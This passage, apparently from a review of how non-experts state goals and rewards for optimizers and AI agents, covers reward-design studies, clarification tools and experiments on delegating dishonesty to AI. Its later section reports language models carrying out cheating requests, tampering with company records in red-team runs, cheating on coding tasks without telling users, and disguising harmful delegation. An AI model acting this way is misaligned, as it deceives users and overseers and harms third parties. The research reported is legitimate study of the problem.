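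*TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for mistakes at three points instead of waiting for finished code. A language model lists the facts in the description, then writes the mathematics and finally writes the program. After each step, another call to a language model reviews the work and sends it back if it finds a mistake. In one case, the model had applied a warehouse's capacity limit to the stock left at the end of the month instead of the stock just after a purchase. The resulting program had no solution, which would have shown the user that something was wrong but not what. The check on the mathematics found the misplaced limit.

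On the researchers' own set of 150 difficult problems, written by operations research experts, accuracy was 87.3% with all the checks and between 66.0% and 69.3% without them. The 87.3% is the best of five runs, so it slightly overstates the full system's accuracy. In a fairer comparison, adding two of the checks to an existing system raised its average accuracy from 52.0% to 70.2%.

TriVAL never asks the user anything. When the description is ambiguous, a language model picks an interpretation from the context and the field's usual conventions, and a second check tests whether the choice fits the text. The factory's planner would get a conventional reading of an unclear rule, which may not be the factory's own. By Ge and colleagues' standard, any such choice that the user hasn't confirmed is a silent assumption. A tool described as "interactive" may not ask the user questions either. *PEARL*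 (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a language model that repeatedly runs its code and revises it from the solver's feedback, with no user involved.

### Reacting to trade-offs

Some missing details are preferences that can't be looked up. A planner who wants deliveries to be both cheap and fast, for example, may not know how many euros a minute is worth until there are real options to compare. Ceyhan's ParetoChat, developed at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, lets the user ask for a plan, look at it and ask for a different one. A language model turns each request into settings for the optimizer, such as weights, targets or limits, and explains what it did. The user can't change the list of goals or the rules of the problem.

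A published conversation shows how this works for cost and delivery time.

| The user's request | What the software did | Cost | Delivery time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plan that balances both goals equally | Gave them equal weights | €9,000 | 36 minutes |
| A faster one, around 30 minutes | Set a target of 30 minutes | €25,000 | 34 minutes |
| Something in between | Gave equal weights within the range of the first two plans | €14,000 | 35 minutes |

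The user never had to state a weight, and the third request makes sense only because the user could refer to the first two plans. But the second answer was misleading. The software said it had looked for a delivery time as close as possible to 30 minutes, yet a plan with exactly 30 minutes existed, at a cost of €100,000. Ceyhan attributes this to the user's earlier request for balance. The user would probably have rejected the expensive plan, but never learned that it existed and could easily have concluded that 34 minutes was the shortest possible time.

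Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two older methods that ask for more technical feedback, such as a target for each goal. An AI agent played the user. It saw each plan's score, calculated from a hidden formula, and tried to find the highest-scoring plan. It looked at an average of 5.3 to 6.6 plans with ParetoChat, depending on the problem, and 8.7 to 25.0 with the older methods.

When the agent looked at fewer plans, it often settled for a worse one. In a problem with three goals and a simple weighted formula, the agent found the best plan in one of 30 runs with ParetoChat and in seven with the better of the older methods. When Ceyhan told the agent to continue for at least 15 rounds, it found the best plan with ParetoChat in nine runs and looked at about 11 plans on average. Real users don't see a score, so it's unclear whether they would know that continuing was worthwhile.

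Ceyhan also tried the system on past data from the company's courier dispatch, including a case with 349 orders and 284 couriers. The system turned "Now minimize delivery delay" into a strict priority, considering the other goals only afterwards. It turned "Now minimize pickup duration", which differs only in the goal, into a set of weights in which each of the other goals counted a tenth as much. The second plan reduced the couriers' total travel time to pickups from 381 to 286 minutes but raised the total delivery delay from 144 to 368 minutes. The software reports the settings it used, so an attentive user could notice the difference, but only if they knew what the settings mean.

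The couriers are among the people the system affects, but a manager couldn't use it to share the work more evenly among them, because the company's three goals cover only delays and travel time to pickups.

### When the user is wrong

Of these projects, only the meeting scheduler included a study of people using it. The others used software to test the asking and answering.

| Study | Who supplied the answers | What counted as success |
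| --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | A program with the original numbers | The original problem's best total |
| Ge and colleagues | A language model with the withheld facts | Asking about each important fact |
| Ceyhan's comparison | An AI agent that saw exact scores | A high score on a hidden formula |
| Abdul Rahman and colleagues; Fang and colleagues | Nobody, since the descriptions were meant to be complete | The benchmark's answer |

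The simulated users are designed not to misremember numbers, misunderstand questions or lose patience. The meeting study can't fill this gap, because office workers know best when they would like to meet, whereas a factory planner asked about a penalty can misreport what the contract says.

If the planner confidently answers "2 yuan", remembering a different customer's contract, SAILOR puts 2 into the code and reduces its uncertainty about the penalty to zero, so it does not ask again. The factory then pays 180 yuan for overtime to avoid a penalty of 72 yuan. The language model's guess of 2 would have led to the same plan, but the software would have kept treating the number as a guess. Checks like VeriSimpl's wouldn't catch the mistake either, because they compare the code with what the user said.

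Showing planners the consequences of their answers would give them another chance to catch mistakes. The software could report that the schedule includes 180 yuan of overtime to avoid a 240-yuan penalty for late delivery, and that delivering late would be cheaper if the penalty were below 1.5 yuan per kilogram. A planner who has never seen a penalty near 240 yuan might then check the contract. SAILOR already solves the problem repeatedly with different numbers, so finding this threshold should take little extra work.

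A mistaken structure is harder to recover from, because even a true answer can make things worse. Suppose the customer refuses late goods altogether, but the software asks the planner for the late-delivery penalty. The planner truthfully replies that there isn't one. The software then sets the penalty to zero, so the factory stops scheduling overtime to deliver that customer's orders on time.

A better first question is whether the order may be late at all. Ge and colleagues want software to ask this kind of question, but people can give misleading answers to it too. A planner who says "never" may mean only that the factory tries hard to be on time. The optimizer would treat "never" as an absolute rule and pay for any amount of overtime, even to avoid a delay that would have cost 72 yuan.

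## Tests of how well non-experts write goals and rewards

The planning tools in the previous section use a language model to turn the user's request into a formula, and most of their tests relied on simulated users. Other researchers have asked real people to write the formal objective themselves, but only for behaviour the researchers had chosen.

### Goals and score tables

Rani and colleagues showed people a video of a robot and asked them to write an objective that would make it behave that way. The robot moved a suitcase around a workspace in one task and stacked blocks in another. In the third, a self-driving car carried a passenger and had to keep its battery charged. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions.

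Participants wrote each objective both as a goal and as a reward function. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward function, they filled in a table of roughly 30 cells, with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. For example, they could give the robot 50 points for exiting the task while holding the suitcase.

In the main study, 15 people did all three tasks, producing 45 goals and 45 reward functions. Eight of the goals (18%) and 21 of the reward functions (47%) were correct, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier.

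The most common mistake was to list steps along the way as if they were part of the final goal. If the robot picks up a suitcase, carries it across the room and puts it down, "the robot is holding the suitcase" is true for most of the video but false at the end. A goal that includes both this fact and the suitcase's final position may be impossible to reach. About 75% of the wrong goals contained false facts like this, while very few left out a fact that was needed. (The paper's results table labels all the wrong goals as incomplete, which seems to be an error.)

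This habit does less harm in a reward function. Points for picking up the suitcase don't stop the robot from putting it down later, and many different tables lead to the same path. The researchers counted a table as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video, so a table could pass with many unnecessary entries, while a single unnecessary fact was enough to make a goal wrong. The gap between 18% and 47% is therefore partly due to how much error each format allows.

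Two follow-ups suggest that the videos also contributed to the poor results. In the first, animations marked each fact that became false. In the second, participants scored only facts, not actions, and did only the suitcase task.

| Version | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards | Self-rated success, goals | Self-rated success, rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% | 14.2 | 10.2 |
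| Videos mark facts that become false | 5 | 73% | 67% | 11.7 | 7.3 |
| Scores for facts alone, one task | 15 | 67% | 67% | 16.5 | 12.8 |

Each follow-up produced only 15 goals and 15 reward functions, so 73% and 67% differ by one answer. Rani and colleagues conclude from the last row that scoring facts alone is harder than scoring facts together with actions. But these participants got more reward functions right than participants in the main study did, and they did only one of the three tasks, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

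The self-ratings run from 0 to 20. They seem to measure how well people thought they had done, since the highest ratings came from another group that found its task easy. If so, participants in every version thought they had done better on goals than on rewards, even in the main study, where their goals were right much less often. The five people who got 73% of their goals right rated themselves lower than the 15 who got 18% right. In the main study, goals took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward table, and 13 of the 15 participants said goals were easier to specify.

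Most of the correct answers were overspecified, meaning they included more than they needed to, although Rani and colleagues had also expected people to say too little. Of the 29 correct objectives in the main study, 22 were overspecified, four were underspecified and three were minimal. In the follow-ups, every correct answer was overspecified. This may not carry over to typed instructions. Someone who can see all seven facts on a screen can easily add one too many, but a health worker typing a goal from memory has no such list and could easily leave something out.

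Reading an objective was much easier than writing one. Another 15 people saw a correct goal or reward table and picked which of three videos it would produce. They chose correctly 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, compared with 33% for guessing. This is encouraging for tools that write a formula for a person to check. But the test was easier than real checking, because one of the three videos always matched. A health worker would have to notice that a faulty formula doesn't lead to what they want, without any videos to compare.

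These tests used tiny samples and very simple worlds, where nothing happened by chance and participants could consider every fact. Five of the 15 people in the main study had taken an AI course, so "non-expert" applies only loosely.

### Programming a household robot

*Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment, in which 409 people in the United States programmed a simulated robot to do household jobs. Each participant used one of four methods to program three of ten tasks. One task was to bring coffee to someone who might be in any of several rooms, and another was to clear all the toys out of the kitchen.

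Two of the methods are ordinary programming, one with a list of steps and the other with if-then rules. The other two use rewards. In the goals-only version, participants state what should be true and give each goal a high, medium or low priority, which the software converts to 5, 3 or 1 points. In the full version, they must also list the facts the robot should track and the actions it may try. All four groups built their programs from ready-made blocks and could watch simulations of the result.

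| What participants wrote | Correct programs | Confidence (out of 5) | Average number of blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A list of steps | 72% | 4.12 | 6.2 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 4.31 | 10.2 |
| Goals only | 60% | 4.05 | 2.8 |
| Goals, facts and actions | 51% | 3.63 | 8.7 |

For tasks involving chance, a program counted as correct only if it worked in all five simulated runs. The researchers left out 53 people who submitted empty programs, so the success rate among everyone who tried was probably somewhat lower.

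Ayalew and colleagues call the goals-only version a viable alternative to ordinary programming. That seems fair, although participants did significantly better overall when they wrote lists of steps. Goals worked best when many situations were possible. For example, when a toy could start in any room, participants who wrote goals succeeded more often than those who wrote if-then rules, probably because a single goal covers every room.

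The full version did worst because it required people to include things they tend to forget. Of the participants who got a program wrong with it, 49% had left out a fact or an action the robot needed. The goals-only version avoids this by including every fact and action automatically, but it takes more computing.

Goals-only programs still failed often. The most common mistake, made by 34% of the participants who got one wrong, was writing a goal for every step instead of the final result. This mistake causes more trouble with the rewards here than in Rani and colleagues' study. Suppose someone gives "the robot is holding the coffee" and "the person has the coffee" the same high priority, and the software awards 5 points for every moment in which either is true. A robot that picks up the cup and stands in the kitchen then earns as many points per moment as it would after delivering the coffee.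 Ayalew and colleagues report that participants' mistakes often left the robot standing still.

Giving delivery a higher priority than holding the cup would fix this example, but participants also had trouble with priorities. In the one task that needed them, 15 participants using the goals-only version failed to put their goals in a clear order. Some also used "and", which joins conditions within one goal, when they needed to rank separate goals.

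Participants also made errors because the robot could sense only the room it was in and remembered nothing. From the playroom, for example, it couldn't tell whether the kitchen was empty. A person who wants the toys out of the kitchen may picture the job ending in the playroom, with the last toy on the floor, but a working goal presumably has to put the robot back in the kitchen. Of the participants whose goals-only programs were wrong, 20% had written a goal that made no sense from the robot's point of view.

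Participants were fairly confident throughout. Those who wrote if-then rules were the most confident, although about a third of their programs failed. The averages don't show whether the people whose programs failed were the confident ones. A clinic or charity would need to know this before relying on a worker's own judgement of a formula.

### Trained people misdesign rewards too

A 2023 experiment gives some reason to doubt that letting only specialists write reward functions would reduce these failures much. Booth et al. gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for a small simulated world.

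In that world, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward of one point for each step without hunger would express this aim exactly, and the available algorithms could learn from it. But 29 of the 30 participants added other terms, and 53% submitted a reward under which the highest-scoring policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid.

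The main cause was the habit of judging each moment separately. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking looks reasonable, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is only hungry, so it collects 0.3 points at every step.

Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids that Booth et al. used. If the agent happens not to become thirsty on the way, it earns 2.7 points walking there. It can then eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, earning 10 points, but it loses 9 points walking back thirsty. The total is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. The agent does better by never leaving the water, so it stays hungry for the whole run.

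Of the submitted rewards, 83% worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 47% worked when food and water were in opposite corners. The walk between adjacent corners is shorter, which makes the trip more worthwhile and helps explain the difference.

Participants could train agents to test their rewards, and on average they tried about four different rewards. But the software picked a new random layout for each agent, so a single good run was weak evidence that a reward worked. In the hardest layouts, which make up a third of the total, food and water are in opposite corners. Someone who tested their final reward only once had a two-in-three chance of not seeing how it performed in one of these.

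Testing also led some people away from better designs. Booth et al. looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen had earlier tried a reward that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted. One participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with such an algorithm, and the submitted one about 1,000. The same could happen in research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight teams who described how they had designed their rewards used trial and error.

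Fully valid rewards were written by 47% of the trained participants, and Rani and colleagues' lay participants got 47% of reward tables right. The figures match by coincidence and aren't comparable, because the tasks differed. The trained group needed a reward that worked in 12 layouts of a world with random events, while the lay group had to reproduce one video in a world without them. Neither study gave both groups the same task, which a fair measure of the effect of expertise would require.

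Training seems to help people see the problem. About 30% of the trained participants mentioned that points accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a situation. But seeing the problem didn't always lead to a good reward. One of them remarked that a positive score for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent stay at the water, yet submitted a reward that gave 0.5 points for that state. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy under that reward leaves the agent hungry.

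### Checking a reward against someone's preferences

People who can't write a formula may still be able to say which of two outcomes they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such preferences to check a reward. An expert ranks some examples of behaviour, and software ranks the same examples by the points they would earn. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. If $P$ pairs of examples are in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ pairs are in opposite orders, with no ties, it is

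$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

so 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

In the paper's example, a reward for a self-driving car gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% risk of crashing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

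The one disagreement is dangerous, even though the score may sound decent. If the only choice is between staying parked and taking the risky trip, the optimizer will choose the trip, and the car will crash one time in ten. The coefficient counts disagreements but doesn't measure how much harm they do.

Two experiments have tested whether the coefficient helps people. Both involved 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, so they are weak evidence about frontline workers. In the first, participants chose between two finished rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The "expert" ranking came from the task's performance measure, so it had none of the slips or changes of mind that a person's ranking might contain.

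In the second, more demanding experiment in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better video in each of 148 pairs, 15 of which were shown to participants. Five participants could see how many points their weights gave each video, and six could also see the coefficient. The spacecraft reached the pad in 63% of test landings with rewards from the group that saw the coefficient, and in 20% with rewards from the other group.

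The result is fragile because so few people took part. The reported p-value of 0.042 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Each person's reward worked either almost always or almost never. Without the coefficient, four people's rewards never got the spacecraft onto the pad, and the fifth person's did so 99% of the time.

Some mistakes were surprisingly basic for people with advanced degrees. One participant gave a positive score for crashing, and two others, one in each group, gave a positive score for moving away from the pad.

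A high coefficient also didn't guarantee a good landing. One reward with a coefficient of 0.68 never got the spacecraft onto the pad, while another with 0.62 always did. One participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward agreed well with the expert's choices (a coefficient of 0.73), but the spacecraft reached the pad only 17% of the time, probably because an agent learning by trial and error rarely lands safely by accident and so gets almost no points to learn from.

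### Building a reward from comparisons

Even with the coefficient, participants in the landing experiment changed their weights an average of 44 times. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a three-step method in which non-experts never set a weight directly.

The first is to list the aims of a task and keep asking why each one matters. A traveller might start with "avoid traffic" and "avoid tolls". These are means to saving time and saving money, which the software can measure as the length of the trip and its cost. Asking why could help with the mistake that participants made in both robot studies, which was to treat a means, such as holding the suitcase, as the goal.

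The second step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a diagram showing which outcomes cause which others. An outcome needs no term of its own if the reward already covers everything that causes it. For example, if tolls and fuel fully determine the cost of a trip, a reward with terms for tolls and fuel needs no separate term for cost. A standard algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers every outcome.

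The answer is only as reliable as the diagram. If someone drew a diagram in which listening to health messages was the only cause of a mother's health, a reward for listening would appear to cover health too. The Indian programme's data suggest that the link between listening and health is much less certain.

The third step finds the weights by asking people to choose between imagined outcomes. With two terms, the traveller's reward is

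$$R = -(w_t \times \text{minutes} + w_c \times \text{dollars})$$

Doubling both weights changes nothing, so only their ratio, $w_t / w_c$, matters. This ratio is the number of dollars the traveller would pay to save one minute. If it lies between $0 and $2, each question can cut that range in half.

| Question | Answer | What a minute is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes for $20, or 30 minutes for $10? | The cheaper trip | $0 to $1 |
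| 20 minutes for $15, or 30 minutes for $10? | The faster trip | $0.50 to $1 |
| 20 minutes for $17.50, or 30 minutes for $10? | The cheaper trip | $0.50 to $0.75 |

Suppose a toll road would save 15 minutes for $12, or $0.80 a minute. That price is higher than every value left in the range, so the software can choose the free road without asking another question. The traveller only answers questions about trips they can picture and never has to name a weight. With more terms, the published method narrows a region of possible weights instead of a range, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

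The method depends on every answer being right. Suppose a minute is worth $0.60 to the traveller, but they misread the first question and pick the faster trip. The range becomes $1 to $2. The later questions all price a minute at more than $1, so the traveller correctly picks the cheaper trip each time. The estimate settles just above $1, and the software will now take the toll road.

Shi and Knox's method never asks the same question twice, so it never gets conflicting answers. They count this as an advantage, but a conflicting answer would have exposed the mistake here. Asking the first question again at the end would take the traveller a few seconds and would probably catch it.

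Shi and Knox present the method and its theory without testing it on people. The nearest evidence for the third step comes from the landing experiment, where Muslimani and colleagues also had software fit the eight weights directly to the expert's 148 choices. With these weights, the spacecraft reached the pad 70% of the time, about as often as with the weights that practitioners had tuned with the coefficient's help. With the simulator's standard reward, it reached the pad every time. The software started with eight suitable terms, whereas Shi and Knox's users would have to come up with their own.

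Another weakness of comparisons is that people can judge only what they can see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which language models write and revise rewards for simulated robots. Two of the researchers watched videos of the resulting behaviour and rated whether each robot had completed its task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's scores was 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients.

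One of those robots scored well on the benchmark for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from a video, so someone choosing between two clips might well have preferred this robot's. Shi and Knox's questions could include the force as a number, but only if someone had included it in the first step.

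## Die-roll experiments on how the form of an instruction changes what people ask for

The people who programmed robots or landed spacecraft in those studies were trying to say what they wanted and made mistakes by accident. But people can also leave something out on purpose because they would rather not write it down. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, most of which gave people a chance to earn extra money by having another person or a machine lie for them. The participants, members of the US public recruited online, chose or wrote the instructions themselves, and the researchers defined what counted as cheating.

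### Three ways to have software report a die roll

The experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls. A participant who reported them honestly earned 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or handed the job to simple software in one of three ways:

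- **Rules:** they filled in which number the software should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Example data:** they picked one of three sets of earlier reports for the software to learn from. One set was honest, one was sometimes too high and one was all sixes.
- **A broad goal:** they set a seven-step dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In a second experiment, with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half of those offered the software used it, regardless of the version. The table includes only the people who used it and those who had to report for themselves. The column on false numbers is calculated from the ten rolls, eight of which were not sixes.

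| Method | People, first experiment | People, second experiment | False numbers a person must enter to request all sixes | Honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting for themselves | 152 | 205 | 8 | 95% |
| Rules | 142 | 104 | 5 | about 75% |
| Example data | 150 | 103 | 0 | about 50% |
| A broad goal | 153 | 99 | 0 | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit only expresses a wish to earn more. The software then changed randomly chosen reports until they added up to the total for that dial setting, so the participant never decided which rolls to misreport.

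This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell from 95% to about 75% when people wrote rules, where every lie is explicit. The researchers had not expected that drop. Delegating may by itself make people feel some distance from the lie. A few people may also have filled in the rules wrongly, and any error that raised the total counted as partial cheating.

The 15% honesty rate for the dial is close to the 14% that random choices would have produced, since only one of the seven settings counted as honest. But random choices would also have put about a sixth of the dishonest participants at the maximum-profit setting, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half chose it. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead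 of these categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial. So the effect looks real, although the 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people wanted a serious lie, because moving one step away from full accuracy would add only about four cents if the steps were even.

### Instructions in free text

In the third study, 390 people reported die rolls themselves and also wrote two instructions, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Afterwards they stated which number they had wanted each agent to report for each roll. The study therefore recorded what people intended separately from what they wrote, which most tests of plain-language tools do not do.

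By this record, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. This was close to the rate for rules and far below the rate for the dial, even though people can be as vague as they like in free text. One possible reason is that people using the dial can be vague without having to write a vague instruction themselves. These participants had also watched videos of agents following honest and dishonest instructions, which made it harder for them to claim they didn't know what would happen. There was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from a person.

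Some instructions were blunt, such as this one from a later tax task, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*: "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another participant told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

GPT-4 classified 26% of the instructions as dishonest, close to the writers' own figure of 25%, but human raters classified 40% as dishonest. Either some writers had hinted at cheating and then didn't admit it, or the raters saw hints that nobody had intended. The data can't show which explanation is right, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that people may understate their own dishonesty.

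### Who carried out the dishonest requests

Another 975 people acted as agents. They could earn five cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat reduced their pay. An agent who reported honestly for someone who wanted all sixes would match only the two real sixes and earn 10 cents instead of 50.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that human agents carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. Both the human agents and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. In a further test with 55 requests for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

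The fourth study used a tax return instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross as tax, so declaring nothing let them keep everything. The analysis covered 695 people who wrote instructions and 869 who acted as agents. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4 carried out 61%. This time people asked for slightly more dishonesty from the machine. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent.

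The tax study also shows how common accidental errors are. The researchers recruited 993 people but removed 257 for giving nonsensical instructions. These people had mostly misunderstood the task and asked the agent to do things like change the tax rate. Removing them was sensible in a study of honesty, but in a working system their instructions would have gone to the software along with the rest.

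### Safeguards and newer models

Köbis and colleagues then tried adding a sentence to discourage cheating. The sentence was a general statement about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. They put it either in the model's standing instructions, which users don't see, or at the end of the user's own message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the six combinations. The other three models mostly continued unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. That combination also worked best in the tax task.

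The researchers consider this discouraging, because someone has to write a separate ban for every task. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview with two of them, Rahwan adds that a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to type a ban on cheating. These problems are serious for a general chatbot but matter less for an agency that runs one narrow tool, since it could attach the ban to every request automatically, as the researchers did. But the agency would have to know in advance what to forbid. "Do not misreport the die" is easy to write, whereas a ban on unfairly passing over difficult patients would itself need interpreting.

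As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the die-roll test with newer models. The closest evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI system played a company founder hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the founder euphemistically called the record of the payment "outdated/confusing" and asked GPT-5.5 to clean up the file, and the model replaced the line with a harmless-sounding one. It refused his later, more open request to rewrite board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment. This is a single conversation, however, and some other models did alter the minutes.

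In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with records every time, GPT-5.5 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, and they warn against ranking models by these rates. Still, the spread suggests that the high compliance of 2024's models no longer reliably predicts what any particular model will do.

A newer model may also cheat without a hint from the user. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Three of the models cheated in 264 runs and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of them. A person who sets a broad goal may therefore benefit from cheating they didn't want and never learned about, so it is even harder to infer their intent from the result.

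### When the gap is deliberate

Tests of plain-language tools usually treat [vagueness as an accident](#) and credit software for filling the gap as the user intended. By that standard, GPT-4's 93% and the humans' 42% measure how faithfully each served the user's intent, and GPT-4 was a better agent than the people who refused to cheat.

The nurse's clinic from the first section shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose two managers each type "Call the patients who will gain the most", and the optimizer picks A and B, who are both young. One manager means what the sentence says, while the other wants the clinic to spend less time on old patients and knows that the sentence will have this effect. The words, the formula and the call list are the same in both cases, so comparing them can't reveal the difference. Asking the managers what they meant would help only if the second one answered honestly.

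Using a language model to translate instructions adds to the problem. If a manager hints that older patients take up a lot of time, the model may write a formula that gives them fewer points, which puts into writing an exclusion the manager never wrote. A record of the manager's instruction may not settle who is responsible. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Rahwan points out that someone who reads "maximize my profit" in a log can't tell whether the user had an innocent goal or wanted the software to cheat.

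Köbis suggests limiting vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as healthcare. That would make these tools less useful, since much of their value comes from accepting broad goals. A health worker can't write a rule for every mother, and in the household-robot study, goals worked best when many situations were possible.

A less restrictive option is to make people confirm the consequences of their instructions. The clinic's software could display the message, "This leaves both older patients without a call. Is that what you want?" The second manager would then have to approve the exclusion openly or drop it. The planning tools that prompt for missing details could do this too, although their designers built them to catch unintentional mistakes.

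It's uncertain how well a confirmation message would work. Köbis describes follow-up research, led by Neele Engelmann, in which explaining how the system worked did not reduce cheating, but labeling a setting "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize profit" did. This suggests that the message should name the harm plainly and that a neutral chart of the results may not be enough.

Holding people accountable could also teach them to hint more carefully. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested a version of this with language models giving the orders. Warning the models that they would be held responsible for their subordinates' actions cut harmful delegation by a DeepSeek model from 65% to 6%, but it could push other models to disguise their requests better. It is unclear whether human managers would react in either way.

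### From a few cents to public services

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, but that evidence comes from people reporting for themselves, and there is no comparable evidence for the dial. Higher stakes could increase the temptation to lie or make people more careful, because a caseworker who is caught may lose their job.

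Honesty is also easier to define for a die roll than for a public service. If the die shows a 3, any other report is false. There is no correct answer to how much priority an older patient deserves, so a manager who chooses a vague goal may be avoiding an argument, leaving room for colleagues' judgement or hiding a motive. Of these reasons, only hiding a motive resembles the behaviour in the experiments.

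Most frontline workers don't earn more when the software favours one patient over another. They are more likely to be tempted by performance targets or by the wish to avoid a painful choice. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) comes closer to the second case. Participants chose between funding a mosquito net for one child and funding vitamin A supplements for seven, with no effect on their own pay. They could also hand over the decision without learning the outcome.

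In two experiments with 5,639 participants, people delegated the decision more often to an AI than to another person. They also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially when a real donation was at stake. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as people persuading themselves that the AI is competent so that they can justify passing on the responsibility. A caseworker who says the software is better at deciding who gets help may therefore be expressing relief at not having to decide as much as trust in the software.

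Delegation sometimes makes people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found this in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in the free-text and tax studies said they would rather do similar work themselves in future. An agency could respect that preference by letting workers make decisions themselves, which would also leave a clear record of who made each one.

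## Agents that bargain on written instructions

An agent that reports die rolls only has to follow its instructions, but one that bargains also faces an opponent with opposing interests. The price therefore depends on both sides' instructions and software, and on some luck. The person who sent the agent sees the price but usually has nothing to compare it with.

### One car, one goal and hundreds of authors

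Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), asked people to write instructions for AI agents that negotiated the sale of a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000. A deal therefore left $4,000 to divide. At a price of $19,500, for example, the buyer gains $2,500 and the seller $1,500.

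Each participant wrote two "strategic playbooks", one for a buying agent and one for a selling agent. They saw examples of good and bad instructions, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their bonus was $1 for every $1,000 of their two agents' average gain. The researchers gave everyone the same goal, so the experiment tests how well people put a known goal into words, and differences in the results can't come from differences in what they wanted.

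Other participants bargained with each other in real time over the same car. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated shoppers, gives the sizes of the two groups as 299 and 304 people. It also reports that each buying agent bargained with many selling agents in a round robin. The company has a stake in the findings because its product depends on the wording of instructions making a large difference.

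The round robin lets the researchers separate the author's effect from chance. In this invented example, two buying agents each face the same three selling agents:

| Price paid | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's agent | $19,400 | $20,100 | $19,900 | $19,800 |
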